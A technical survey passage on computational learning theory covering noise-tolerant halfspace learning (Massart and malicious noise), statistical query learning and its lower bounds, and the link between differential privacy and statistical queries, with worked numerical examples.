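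Learners can run faster if their error only has to be close to a multiple of opt. For inputs uniform on the sphere, Daniely's *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2015) achieves error (1 + μ)opt + α for any fixed μ > 0 in time polynomial in d and 1/α. With opt = 0.05 and μ = 0.1, the error is 0.055 + α. For inputs made of bits, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) achieves error equal to a fixed power of η plus α, again in time polynomial in d and 1/α. This guarantee also holds under nasty noise, but if the power is below 1, the error can be much larger than η.

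### Massart noise

Halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time under random classification noise for every distribution of inputs, but learning them under agnostic noise is intractable. Massart noise lies between the two. For each input x, an adversary chooses a probability η(x) between 0 and η, where η < 1/2, and the label of x flips with that probability. Equivalently, the adversary gains control of each label with probability η and then decides whether to flip it. The adversary therefore cannot make the false label of any input more likely than the true one.

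Sloan asked in 1988 whether a polynomial-time algorithm could learn disjunctions ("at least one of these features is present") under such noise. The question stayed open for three decades. Even with at most 1% noise, no known polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed an error of 49%. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) answered the question for all halfspaces with an algorithm that achieves a disagreement rate of η + α for every distribution of inputs.

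The algorithm is easiest to follow for halfspaces through the origin with a margin, where every input lies at least some distance γ from the true boundary. A candidate halfspace with weights w pays for each mislabelled example in proportion to the example's distance from its boundary, and earns a smaller amount for each correct one. With η = 0.10, the price is 0.9 times the distance and the reward 0.1 times the distance, so a candidate that disagrees with 10% of the labels at a given distance breaks even there. In general, if w disagrees with the label of x with probability e(x), its expected loss at x is

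(e(x) − λ) · |w · x|,

where λ is set just above η. The true halfspace has e(x) = η(x), which is below λ everywhere, so its total loss is negative. The loss function is convex, so the learner can find weights whose total loss is negative as well.

These weights may still misclassify many inputs, because a few correct answers far from the boundary can outweigh many mistakes near it. But a negative total means that the disagreement rate is below λ among the inputs beyond some distance T from the boundary. The learner finds such a T from the sample, fixes its answers for those inputs, removes them and repeats on the rest. The final hypothesis is a list of halfspaces, each with its own region. Diakonikolas and colleagues handled data without a margin by first transforming the inputs so that enough of them lie away from every possible boundary. They also proved that minimizing a single convex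 loss over all inputs can do no better than guessing, even with a margin. Under random noise the learner can correct such a loss for the known average effect of the label flips, but under Massart noise that effect varies from input to input in a way the learner doesn't know.

An error of η + α can be far above opt. Suppose labels are flipped with probability 0.2 on a tenth of the inputs and never on the rest. Then η is 0.2 and opt is only 0.02, but the guarantee is 0.2 + α. Measured against the true halfspace, the guarantee is 2η + α. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjectured that improving the guarantee is computationally hard. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) supports the conjecture by showing that the error of polynomial-time statistical query algorithms stays of order η, even when opt is far smaller. This leaves open whether an algorithm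 that uses individual examples directly could do better.

Restricting the inputs helps here too. Polynomial-time algorithms reach opt + α when inputs are uniform on the sphere, and *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) extends efficient learning to a broader family of distributions. With a margin, the remaining question is how many examples are needed. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) argues that reaching error η + α is then no harder under Massart noise than under random noise. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) compares its algorithm with a known lower bound on the order of 1/(γα²) examples, which applies to efficient statistical query algorithms even under random noise.

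### Malicious noise on halfspaces

A malicious adversary can also invent inputs and place them where they distort a linear fit most. No learner can tolerate a noise rate above α/(1 + α), but the general conversion by Kearns and Li gives an efficient learner for halfspaces that tolerates only about α/d. Later algorithms closed most of this gap by making assumptions about the clean inputs, which make false inputs easier to detect.

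Kalai and colleagues reached a rate of about α/d^(1/4) for inputs uniform on the sphere by discarding examples that lie too close to one another. This works because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, while an adversary has to crowd its points together to pull the fit in one direction. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio reduced the dependence on d to a logarithm, but their rate has a higher power of α. It is of order α²/log(d/α) on the sphere and α³/log²(d/α) for log-concave inputs with equal variance in all directions. For α = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the new rate on the sphere improves on the earlier one only when d is in the billions.

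Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, gave an algorithm that tolerates a noise rate of order α for log-concave inputs, which matches the limit up to a constant. The algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted data vary no more in any direction than clean data would. It fits a halfspace to the weighted data, then repeats the process, concentrating on examples near the new boundary. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, reports that later algorithms achieved the same order against nasty noise.

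Shen combined this weighting with a margin γ, and the resulting tolerated rate depends on neither α nor d. The clean inputs must come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions, and γ must be at least of order log(1/α)/√d. The algorithm computes weights once and then minimizes a weighted hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly by a sufficient distance and grows linearly for the others.

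At the minimum of this loss, the pulls of all the examples on the halfspace cancel. Suppose the resulting halfspace mislabels a clean input, and a fraction ρ of the sample consists of clean examples in a thin slab around that input. Each of them pulls in the right direction with strength at least γ, so the false examples must offset a total pull of at least ργ. Without weights, a false example can pull with strength 1, so a fraction η = ργ is enough, and Talwar's 2020 analysis of the unweighted loss accordingly gave a tolerance of order γ. Shen's weights keep the variance in every direction at order γ², so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the false examples can pull with a total strength of only about √η · γ. To match ργ, the adversary needs η of order ρ², which is a constant.

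This is consistent with the limit α/(1 + α), whose proof needs two rules that differ only on a rare input. Such rules don't exist under Shen's conditions. A log-concave distribution cannot have a gap in the middle, so the margin forces each of the 64 components to lie entirely on one side of the true boundary. If two possible true halfspaces disagree at all, they therefore disagree on at least 1/64 of the inputs. To make them indistinguishable, an adversary needs η/(1 − η) ≥ 1/64, which means a noise rate η of at least 1/65, about 1.5%.

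The constant Shen proves is far lower, at 2^(−32), or about one false example in four billion. For d = 100, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the theorem requires about 5 × 10^11 examples, of which about 130 may be false. Shen made little effort to optimize the constants, but says the approach cannot bring the rate close to 1/2. For ordinary values of α, the order-α guarantee of Awasthi and colleagues may well tolerate more noise.

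| Algorithm | Condition on clean inputs | Tolerated malicious noise, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | None | α/d |
| Kalai and colleagues | Uniform on the sphere | α/d^(1/4), up to logarithms |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Uniform on the sphere | α²/log(d/α), up to logarithms |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Log-concave | α³/log²(d/α) |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Log-concave | α |
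| Long and Servedio | Margin γ | αγ · √log(1/γ) |
| Talwar | Margin and log-concave mixture | γ |
| Shen | Margin and log-concave mixture | Constant; proved for 2^(−32) |

*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) traces part of this weakness to using variance alone to find outliers. Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1 in some direction. A distribution with that mean and variance can place a mass of up to 1/(1 + c²) at distance c, so checking the variance cannot rule out an outlying group of nearly 1% of the data at distance 10. Each point there has ten times the influence of a point at distance 1. If the clean data are Gaussian, checking the first four moments lowers the possible mass at distance 10 to 0.02%. These figures follow from classical results about moments, which Li applies to outlier removal.

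Sum-of-squares proofs certify bounds on moments up to a chosen even degree 2t, in time that grows like n^(O(t)). In a new analysis, Li claims that such checks limit the pull of the false examples to order η^(1 − 1/(2t)). For η = 0.01, and leaving out a constant that grows with t, that is 0.10 at degree 2 and 0.032 at degree 4. Li also constructs a mixture on which no weighting based on variance alone, without using the labels, beats the degree-2 value. Higher degrees help only to a limited extent, because the tolerated rate never exceeds ρ/4. A second barrier concerns the factor log(1/α) in Shen's margin. A learner of this type needs either a degree of order log(1/α) or a margin of at least order √log(1/α)/√d.

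These results come from an August 2026 preprint and need independent checking. Part of the claim that the margin barrier is tight depends on an estimate that Li does not prove. The sum-of-squares lower bound covers one direction at a time, and the joint problem in d dimensions is still open for degrees above 2. Even if every proof holds, the barriers apply only to methods that compute weights once from certified moments. They do not rule out other efficient algorithms, possibly including ones that filter repeatedly near the current boundary, as Awasthi, Balcan and Long's does.

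## Learning from statistical queries

The fast algorithms for noisy halfspaces mostly rely on special properties of halfspaces or their inputs. Kearns gave a more general approach in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1993; journal version 1998). He proved that an efficient learner for any class can tolerate randomly flipped labels if it uses its data only to estimate averages, and he formalized this restriction as the statistical query (SQ) model.

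### From a sample to an average

A statistical query consists of a function q, which gives every labelled example a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The SQ oracle replies with a number within τ of the true average of q(x, c(x)), where c is the true rule and x comes from D. It may return any such number, even the least helpful one, and the learner must still reach error α. Kearns allowed q only the values 0 and 1, so the true average is the probability of some event. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries that are quick to evaluate, and 1/τ is also at most polynomial. The definition has no failure probability β because the oracle's error never exceeds τ.

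Thresholds are easy to learn this way. Suppose the temperatures of the failing machine part are recorded to 20 binary digits. The learner tries the cut-off s = 0.5 and requests the probability that a temperature is at least s and has label 0, and the probability that it is below s and has label 1, each with tolerance α/2. The first is positive only if s is too low and the second only if s is too high, so at least one is zero and the other is the error of s. If both answers are at most α/2, the error of s is at most α and the learner stops. Otherwise, the answer above α/2 shows whether to raise or lower s. Halving the remaining range each time takes about 20 rounds, or 40 queries.

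To run such a learner on real data, we replace the oracle with averages over a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is off by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2nτ²). Adding this up over k queries shows that

n = ln(2k/β)/(2τ²)

examples answer all k of them correctly with probability at least 1 − β. For k = 40, α = 0.05 (so τ = 0.025) and β = 0.01, that is about 7,200 examples.

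This count assumes that the learner fixes its queries before looking at the data. The threshold learner chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, and a sample can give misleading answers to queries that depend on it. Drawing 7,200 fresh examples for every query avoids the problem but requires 288,000 in total. Kearns instead uses one sample large enough to answer every query the learner could make. There are about 2^21 possible queries here, but the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of that number, so about 16,000 examples are enough. If the set of possible queries is infinite, its VC dimension replaces the logarithm.

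A learner that reads individual examples needed only 93 for the same task, so a learner restricted to averages needs many more examples. The gap is far larger for conjunctions. The SQ learner requests, for each of the d features, the probability that the feature is missing from an example labelled 1, and it keeps the features whose answer is at most α/(2d). A feature in the true rule has probability 0, so it is kept. Any other kept feature has probability at most α/d, so together these features add at most α to the error. With d = 100 and α = 0.05, the tolerance α/(2d) is 0.00025 and the formula gives 79 million examples, against 1,479 for the learner that deletes features one example at a time.

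### Undoing random label noise

What the learner gets in return is tolerance of random classification noise at any rate η below 1/2. Consider first a query whose value switches between 0 and 1 whenever the label does, such as "the label is 1", and let P be its average on clean data. Label flips affect this average exactly as they affect the rate at which a rule disagrees with the labels, so the noisy average is

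η + (1 − 2η)P,

and the learner recovers P by subtracting η and dividing by 1 − 2η. Suppose temperatures are uniform, the true threshold is 0.6 and η = 0.2. Then 40% of the true labels are 1, and so are 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 44% of the noisy ones. The correction gives (0.44 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.4.

Many queries depend on the label only for some inputs. For example, "the temperature is at least 0.5 and the label is 0" has value 0 for every temperature below 0.5, whatever the label. Kearns therefore separates the inputs for which the label matters from the rest. The learner can identify them without trusting any label by evaluating q on each input with both possible labels. In this example the label matters for half of the inputs, and the clean average is 0.1, the probability of a temperature between 0.5 and 0.6. With noisy labels, the query has value 1 for 80% of those temperatures and 20% of the ones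 above 0.6, so the noisy average is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. The learner now subtracts η times one half instead of η, which gives (0.16 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.1. If a query has value 1 on some inputs regardless of the label, the learner estimates their contribution to the average separately and leaves it uncorrected.

The correction is different for queries with values −1 and 1. Flipping a label that affects the query's value reverses the sign of that value, so the noisy average is (1 − 2η)P and the learner only has to divide by 1 − 2η. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) defines queries with values −1 and 1 but gives the correction for values 0 and 1. In the 40% example, P on the new scale is −0.2 and the noisy average is −0.12. Dividing by 0.6 recovers −0.2, while the paper's formula would give −0.53.

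Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, found a version that covers every case, including queries with arbitrary real values. It replaces q(x, y) with

[(1 − η)q(x, y) − ηq(x, y′)]/(1 − 2η),

where y′ is the opposite label. The average of this new function on noisy data equals the average of q on clean data. With η = 0.2 and a query that depends on the label, an example that satisfies the query counts as 4/3 and one that would satisfy it with the opposite label counts as −1/3.

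Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies sampling errors, so the learner has to estimate noisy averages to within about τ(1 − 2η). This multiplies the sample size by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 for η = 0.2 and 100 for η = 0.45. If the learner knows only an upper bound on η, it can run once for each of many guesses at η and keep the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels in a further sample. Ignoring constant factors, for τ = 0.025 and an upper bound of 0.45, Kearns's grid has 4,000 guesses, while Aslam and Decatur needed 92 because they spaced the guesses unevenly.

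The theorem also holds for a single distribution, and it led to several new algorithms. One of them learns halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The probability that two such halfspaces disagree is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. If the label agrees with the sign of the first measurement on 75% of inputs, the weight vector is therefore 45 degrees from the first axis, and the first weight is cos 45°, or about 0.71. One query per measurement, with a tolerance of order α/d, is enough to find all the weights.

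Noise that arrives in bursts causes no extra difficulty. Kearns considers an adversary who decides in advance how likely each successive label is to flip, subject to an average of at most η. A learner that shuffles its sample can treat the flips as ordinary random noise. But the adversary must choose these probabilities without seeing the inputs, so the result does not extend to Massart noise.

Kearns found SQ versions of practically all the efficient PAC algorithms known at the time, with the notable exception of those for parity functions. The converse of his theorem is false, because a specially built class of parities can be learned efficiently with random noise but not from statistical queries. Jackson (2001) proved in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* that an SQ learner is not always the fastest noise-tolerant one.

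### A budget for false examples

A learner can undo random flips because it knows their average effect. It has no such knowledge about examples that an attacker injects, but it does know how much damage they can do to an average. Suppose a fraction η of the data is false and q has average R on the false part. The corrupted average is

(1 − η)P + ηR,

which differs from P by η|R − P|, and so by at most η, the same limit as for replaced examples.

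An SQ learner tolerates errors of up to τ. If η plus the sampling error is at most τ, every answer computed from the corrupted data is one that the oracle could have given, so the unmodified learner reaches error α. Aslam and Decatur prove this for malicious noise by adding the two errors together. It makes little difference whether the attacker sees the sample first, and *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) extends this to SQ learners under all standard kinds of corruption.

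The threshold learner has a tolerance of τ = 0.025 for a target error of α = 0.05. If an attacker replaces 2% of the sample, 0.005 of the tolerance remains for sampling error, and the learner needs about 400,000 examples, of which 8,000 may be false. With more data, the fraction of false examples it can tolerate approaches 2.5%. No learner that outputs a deterministic hypothesis can tolerate a larger fraction under nasty noise, because noise at rate η can force an error of 2η.

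The defence protects conjunctions much less. Their tolerance of α/(2d) allows for only one false example in 4,000 when d = 100. No learner that uses only positive examples can succeed at about twice that rate.

Random and malicious noise can also occur together. Decatur (1995), in *Learning in Hybrid Noise Environments Using Statistical Queries*, describes a smooth trade-off between them. Such a trade-off arises because correcting for random noise increases the effect of malicious examples. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the corrected query takes values from −1/3 to 4/3, so each false example can shift the average 5/3 times as much as it could without the correction. The threshold learner can then tolerate only 1.5% malicious examples, down from 2.5%.

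No SQ learner can have a tolerance much larger than α, at least for classes with v > 1. Kearns considers a distribution that gives probability 1 − 2α to one input, whose label is known. The average of any query with values 0 and 1 is then either at most 2α or at least 1 − 2α, and the learner can work out which without asking the oracle. The oracle can answer 2α in the first case and 1 − 2α in the second, so the learner learns nothing from a query with tolerance 2α. The budget for false examples is therefore at most of order α, which the limit α/(1 + α) for malicious noise also implies.

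### Malicious noise at a rate proportional to α

*Statistical Queries and Faulty PAC Oracles* (Decatur, 1993) showed that an SQ learner can tolerate malicious noise at a rate proportional to τ. But τ may be much smaller than α, and may shrink faster as the learner aims for greater accuracy. Aslam and Decatur proved that every efficiently SQ-learnable class has a learner that tolerates malicious noise at a rate proportional to α, up to a logarithmic factor.

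They first changed how a query specifies its accuracy, using a relative error μ and a threshold θ. The answer must be within a factor 1 ± μ of the true average, unless the average is below θ, when the oracle may just report that the average is small. Common events then need only a rough estimate. The conjunction learner can use μ = 1/2 and θ = α/d, which for d = 100 and α = 0.05 reduces the sample from 79 million to about 240,000.

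On malicious data, the simulation tolerates a noise rate of μθ/32. To control how μ and θ depend on α, Aslam and Decatur use boosting, which combines several crude hypotheses into an accurate one. They run the original learner on the order of log(1/α) times with a target error of 1/4, each time reweighting D to emphasize inputs that earlier hypotheses got wrong. An average under the new weights is a ratio of two averages under D, and the denominator can be as small as a constant times α/log(1/α). Estimating the ratio to within a constant relative error therefore requires estimating the two averages to within an absolute error of about that size.

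Let μ₀ and θ₀ be the smallest relative error and threshold that the original learner uses when its target error is 1/4. The tolerated rate is then of order

μ₀²θ₀ · α/log(1/α).

Reyzin states the result as a rate of order α up to logarithmic factors, omitting the factor μ₀²θ₀. This factor does not depend on α, but it can depend on the number of features and the complexity of the true rule. For the hundred-feature conjunctions, μ₀ = 1/2 and θ₀ = (1/4)/100 = 1/400, so the omitted factor is 1/1,600.

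A better learner can reduce the factor. If the true conjunction contains only m of the d features, Aslam and Decatur obtain a tolerance of order α/(m log(1/α)), regardless of how many irrelevant features there are. Their learner first discards features that are missing too often from positive examples. It then builds a conjunction greedily to exclude the negative examples. Every negative example lacks at least one of the m relevant features, so one of these is missing from at least 1/m of the negative examples that remain. The learner adds a feature that is missing from at least 1/(2m) of them and repeats. After 2m · ln(2/α) rounds, at most a fraction α/2 remains. For m = 3 and α = 0.05, that takes about 22 rounds, so the hypothesis may contain about 22 features instead of 3.

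Ignoring constants, the tolerance in this example is 0.6%, compared with α/d = 0.05% for the simpler method. But the constants in the proof are large, and including them reduces the guaranteed tolerance to at most about one false example in 100,000. The simpler method then tolerates more unless there are thousands of features.

### Counting nearly uncorrelated rules

Statistical queries have limits that do not depend on noise or computing time. These limits are easiest to state with labels −1 and 1. The correlation of two rules f and g under D is the average of f(x)g(x), which equals 1 minus twice the probability that they disagree, so uncorrelated rules disagree with probability 1/2. The SQ dimension s of a class under D is the largest number for which the class contains s rules whose pairwise correlations all lie between −1/s and 1/s. Blum, Furst and colleagues introduced this dimension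 in 1994 and proved that a learner with tolerance τ needs at least (sτ² − 1)/2 queries.

Szörényi found a short proof in 2009 for correlational queries. Such a query requests the average of g(x)y for some function g with values between −1 and 1, which is the correlation of g with the label. Any query q can be split into

½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)] · y.

The first part ignores the label, so a learner that knows D can compute its average without the oracle. The second part is a correlational query. So correlational queries are as powerful as general ones when the distribution is fixed and known, as Bshouty and Feldman showed in 2002. They are weaker in distribution-free learning. Reyzin cites a 2011 proof by Feldman that halfspaces are learnable from general statistical queries but not from correlational ones.

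For Szörényi's proof, take s rules as in the definition and suppose that the oracle answers every query with 0. This answer is legitimate unless the true rule has a correlation with g above τ or below −τ. Let a be the number of rules with correlation above τ. The sum F of these a rules has correlation greater than aτ with g. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of that correlation is at most the average of F(x)². Expanding this average gives a terms equal to 1 and fewer than a² terms of at most 1/s each. Hence

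a²τ² ≤ a + a²/s, and so a ≤ s/(sτ² − 1),

provided that sτ² is greater than 1. The same bound holds for rules with correlation below −τ. Each answer thus eliminates at most 2s/(sτ² − 1) of the s rules, and eliminating them all takes at least (sτ² − 1)/2 queries.

With s = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each query eliminates at most 202 rules, so the learner needs at least 50 queries. Stopping early does not help, because the same counting argument applies to the learner's final hypothesis. That hypothesis has a correlation above 0.1 with at most 101 rules, so if any other rule is the true one, it is right on at most 55% of inputs. For parity functions on 100 bits, s is 2^100, and the learner needs more than 10^17 queries even with a tolerance of one in a million.

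The VC dimension of these parities is only 100, so a class can need few examples and still require an enormous number of queries. In general, s is at least of order v and at most exponential in v. A large s is a problem for most existing algorithms because they can run on statistical queries. Reyzin lists gradient descent, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and many other standard methods among them. The few known exceptions include variants of Gaussian elimination and hashing.

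### Queries without a true rule

If s is small, a learner can do slightly better than guessing. It takes a largest set of nearly uncorrelated rules and requests the correlation of each rule with the labels. At least one correlation must differ from zero by an amount of order 1/s, since otherwise adding the true rule would give a larger set. If s is small for every distribution, boosting can use this slight advantage to produce a rule with error α.

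Under a single distribution, a small s may not be enough to learn accurately. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits and each rule has the form "feature 1 is present, or an odd number of features in some other group are present". Any two of these rules have correlation 1/2, so s is only 2, and always answering 1 gives an error of 1/4. Getting a lower error requires identifying the group, which is a parity problem and takes exponentially many queries.

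Feldman found a characterization in 2012 that works for any target accuracy, and Reyzin notes that it also covers agnostic learning. For a known distribution of inputs, it can be described using a guess ψ(x), between −1 and 1, at the average label of each input x. A query g reveals a gap if the average of g(x)y differs from the average of g(x)ψ(x) by more than some amount γ. Agnostic learning takes few queries exactly when every guess ψ has a short list of queries and a single hypothesis h such that h has error at most opt + α for any labels on which no query in the list reveals a gap.

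Such lists are enough for learning. The learner starts with ψ = 0 and makes the queries on the list for ψ. If none shows a gap, it outputs h. If some g does, it adds γg to ψ or subtracts it, depending on the direction of the gap, clips ψ to [−1, 1], and repeats with the list for the new ψ. Each update lowers the average squared distance between ψ and the true average labels by at least γ². This distance is at most 1 at the start, so there are at most 1/γ² updates, or 100 for γ = 0.1. Errors in the oracle's answers change only the constants.

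The lists are also necessary. Given a learner with tolerance γ and any guess ψ, we can answer all the learner's queries as if ψ(x) were the true average label. These answers are valid for any labels with no gap on the queries, so the learner's hypothesis must be good for all such labels. The learner's queries form the list, and its hypothesis is h.

Consequently, no efficient SQ learner can learn even conjunctions agnostically. Suppose the inputs are uniform bits and the labels follow the parity of about log₂ d features, with the sign chosen so that an input with all of these features gets label 1. The conjunction of the same features beats random guessing by about 1/d. An agnostic learner with α below 1/d would therefore also have to beat random guessing, which an SQ learner can't do efficiently because the number of such parities grows faster than any polynomial in d.

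### Altered inputs at prediction time

An adversary who cannot change the training data may still change the inputs to the learned hypothesis. For each input x, let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary can substitute for x, including x itself. The robust error of h is the probability that U(x) contains some x′ for which h(x′) differs from the true label of x. If the adversary can move a temperature by up to 0.02 and temperatures are uniformly distributed, even the true threshold has a robust error of 0.04, because the adversary can make it mislabel any temperature within 0.02 of the cut-off.

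Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that finite VC dimension is still enough for learning. For any choice of the sets U(x), their learner comes within α of the lowest robust error in the class, though their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in v. The learner may output a hypothesis outside the class, which is necessary in general because some classes of VC dimension 1 have no successful proper learner.

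Finding a robust hypothesis can still take too long. In 2019, Bubeck, Price and colleagues constructed a high-dimensional classification task for which a robust classifier exists and can be found from a modest number of examples, given unlimited time. A non-robust classifier for the same task is easy to learn. But any SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries, or an extremely small tolerance, to find a robust one, because the features that make a classifier robust barely affect any average the algorithm can request. Like other SQ lower bounds, this one does not rule out an efficient algorithm that uses individual examples in some other way.

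## Private learning and its match with statistical queries

A statistical query learner succeeds even when every answer it gets is slightly wrong. The data holder can therefore add small errors to the answers to hide what any one person contributed. Differential privacy measures how well these errors hide each person's contribution.

### The definition and two basic mechanisms

Let z be a data set of n records, and let z′ be the same data set with one record replaced. A randomized algorithm A is ε-differentially private if every such pair and every set S of possible outputs satisfy

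Pr[A(z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(z′) ∈ S].

Under ε-differential privacy with ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If an output has probability 10% when the data contain a patient's true record, its probability is between 6.1% and 16.5% when any other record replaces it. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

For a learner, a record is an example, consisting of an input and its label. The learner has to be accurate only on random samples, but it has to be private on every data set, including those that fit no rule in the class. Privacy losses add up, so if k algorithms run on the same data and each is ε/k-private, their outputs together are ε-private. Further processing of the outputs does not weaken this guarantee.

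The Laplace mechanism protects a number by adding random noise scaled to the number's sensitivity, which is the most that replacing one record can change it. The noise has density proportional to e^(−|x|/λ), where λ is the sensitivity divided by ε. Replacing one record then changes the output's density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. For example, the average of a query with values between 0 and 1 over 1,000 records has sensitivity 0.001. With ε = 0.5, λ is 0.002, and the noise exceeds 0.006 in either direction only 5% of the time. If the average is 0.4 and every value is 0 or 1, random sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.015, so the noise adds little error.

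The exponential mechanism, due to McSherry and Talwar, protects a choice. Suppose a learner wants a rule h with few mistakes m(h) on the sample. It picks h with probability proportional to

e^(−ε · m(h)/2).

Replacing one record changes each m(h) by at most 1, so each weight and the sum of the weights change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of choosing any rule therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose 200 temperatures lie evenly between 0 and 1, the true threshold is 0.5, and the candidate thresholds are 0, 0.1, ..., 1. Each step away from 0.5 adds 20 mistakes, which for ε = 0.5 multiplies the weight by e^(−5), or about 0.0067. The learner therefore picks 0.5 with probability 98.7%.

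### Answering a learner's queries privately

Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Privacy*, studied a trusted administrator who adds noise to the answers to queries about a database. Any SQ learner can work through such an administrator. For k queries, each answer gets a privacy allowance of ε/k, so the Laplace noise has λ = k/(εn). As Gupta, Hardt and colleagues (2010), in *Privately Releasing Conjunctions and the Statistical Query Barrier*, calculate, all k noise terms stay below τ with probability at least 1 − β if

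n ≥ k · ln(k/β)/(ετ).

The learner's tolerance must cover sampling error as well as the noise added for privacy. The threshold learner made 40 queries with τ = 0.025 and needed about 16,000 examples without privacy. If we give half the tolerance and half the failure probability to each source of error, the noise requires about 58,000 examples for ε = 0.5 and sampling requires about 66,000, so the larger sample is enough for both. This is about four times as many examples as the learner needed without privacy.

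The private version of the SQ learner for hundred-feature conjunctions needs only a third more data than the original. Reserving a tenth of the tolerance for the noise added for privacy raises the sample from 79 million to about 105 million examples. The increase is this small because the tolerance, 0.00025, requires a large sample, and at that size sampling error dominates. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

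For a large number k of queries, Gaussian noise is better than Laplace noise. It gives (ε, δ)-privacy, and the noise in each answer then grows with √k instead of k, apart from logarithmic factors. In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2013) estimate the overhead of the simulation by Blum and colleagues at a factor of about √k/ε over a direct implementation without privacy. This factor is about 13 for 40 queries and ε = 0.5, but the estimate ignores the tolerance τ and is too high when τ is small.

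### A private learner for any finite class

The private learner that Kasiviswanathan and colleagues first presented in 2008 applies the exponential mechanism over all the rules in the class C, without using statistical queries.

For the hundred-feature conjunctions with clean labels, ε = 0.5, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, about 12,000 examples are enough, compared with 1,479 without privacy. Except with probability 0.3%, every rule with error above 0.05 makes at least 300 mistakes on the sample, so its weight is at most e^(−75). The true rule makes no mistakes and has weight 1. The class has about e^69 rules, so all the bad rules together weigh at most 0.3% as much as the true one, and the learner almost certainly picks a rule with error at most 0.05.

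In the agnostic case, the learner comes within α of opt with a sample of order

(ln|C| + ln(1/β)) · max{1/(εα), 1/α²}.

Non-private agnostic learning already needs on the order of 1/α² examples, so privacy changes the order of the sample size only if ε is smaller than α. With clean labels, privacy increases the sample size by a factor of order 1/ε.

The learner can take a very long time to run, because it has to weigh every rule, and there are about 10^30 conjunctions. But if we ignore computing time, privacy hardly restricts what is learnable. If some algorithm, private or not, learns a class from polynomially many examples and describes its hypotheses in polynomially many bits, then there are at most 2^poly(d) possible hypotheses, and the exponential mechanism can choose among them using a polynomial sample. Infinite classes are harder. The version of the bound that uses the VC dimension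 v multiplies v by the logarithm of the number of possible inputs, so it is useless when that number is infinite.

### Randomizing before anyone sees the data

Both mechanisms need a trusted party with access to the raw records. In the local model there is none. Each person applies a local randomizer R to their own record and sends only the result. For any two records u and u′ and every message w, R must satisfy

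Pr[R(u) = w] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(u′) = w].

The idea comes from surveys. Warner considered having respondents answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 2, so ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the truthful answer is yes for 40% of people, 46.7% of the replies are yes. The false answers have the same effect as random classification noise with η = 1/3, and the analyst can correct for them in the same way.

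Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that the classes learnable in the local model are exactly those learnable from statistical queries, up to polynomial factors. One direction extends the survey method. To estimate the average of a query g with values between 0 and 1, each person sends g(u) plus Laplace noise with λ = 1/ε, and the learner averages the messages. A single message gives little away, but the noise largely cancels in the average. If the learner uses a new group of people for each of its k queries, it needs on the order of

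k · log(k/β)/(ε²τ²)

people in total. For queries with values 0 and 1, Warner's method also works. With ε = 0.5, a person reports the true value with probability 62%, which multiplies the usual sample by 16.7. The threshold learner then needs 40 groups of about 120,000, or 4.8 million people. With a trusted administrator, 66,000 were enough. The difference arises because the local protocol adds noise to every record and the administrator adds it once to each average.

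### Simulating a randomizer with statistical queries

The converse is more surprising, because a local randomizer may be any procedure at all, and its messages need not look like averages. An SQ learner never sees a record, so it cannot run R on one. But it can produce messages with almost the right probabilities. For a random record u, the message w has probability

p(w) = average over u of Pr[R(u) = w],

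which is an average that the learner can request. There may be far too many possible messages to request p(w) for each of them, so the learner uses rejection sampling. It runs R on some fixed record that it makes up, which gives message w with a known probability q(w). It then accepts w with probability

p(w)/(e^ε · q(w))

and otherwise starts again. Privacy guarantees that p(w) is at most e^ε · q(w), so the acceptance probability never exceeds 1.

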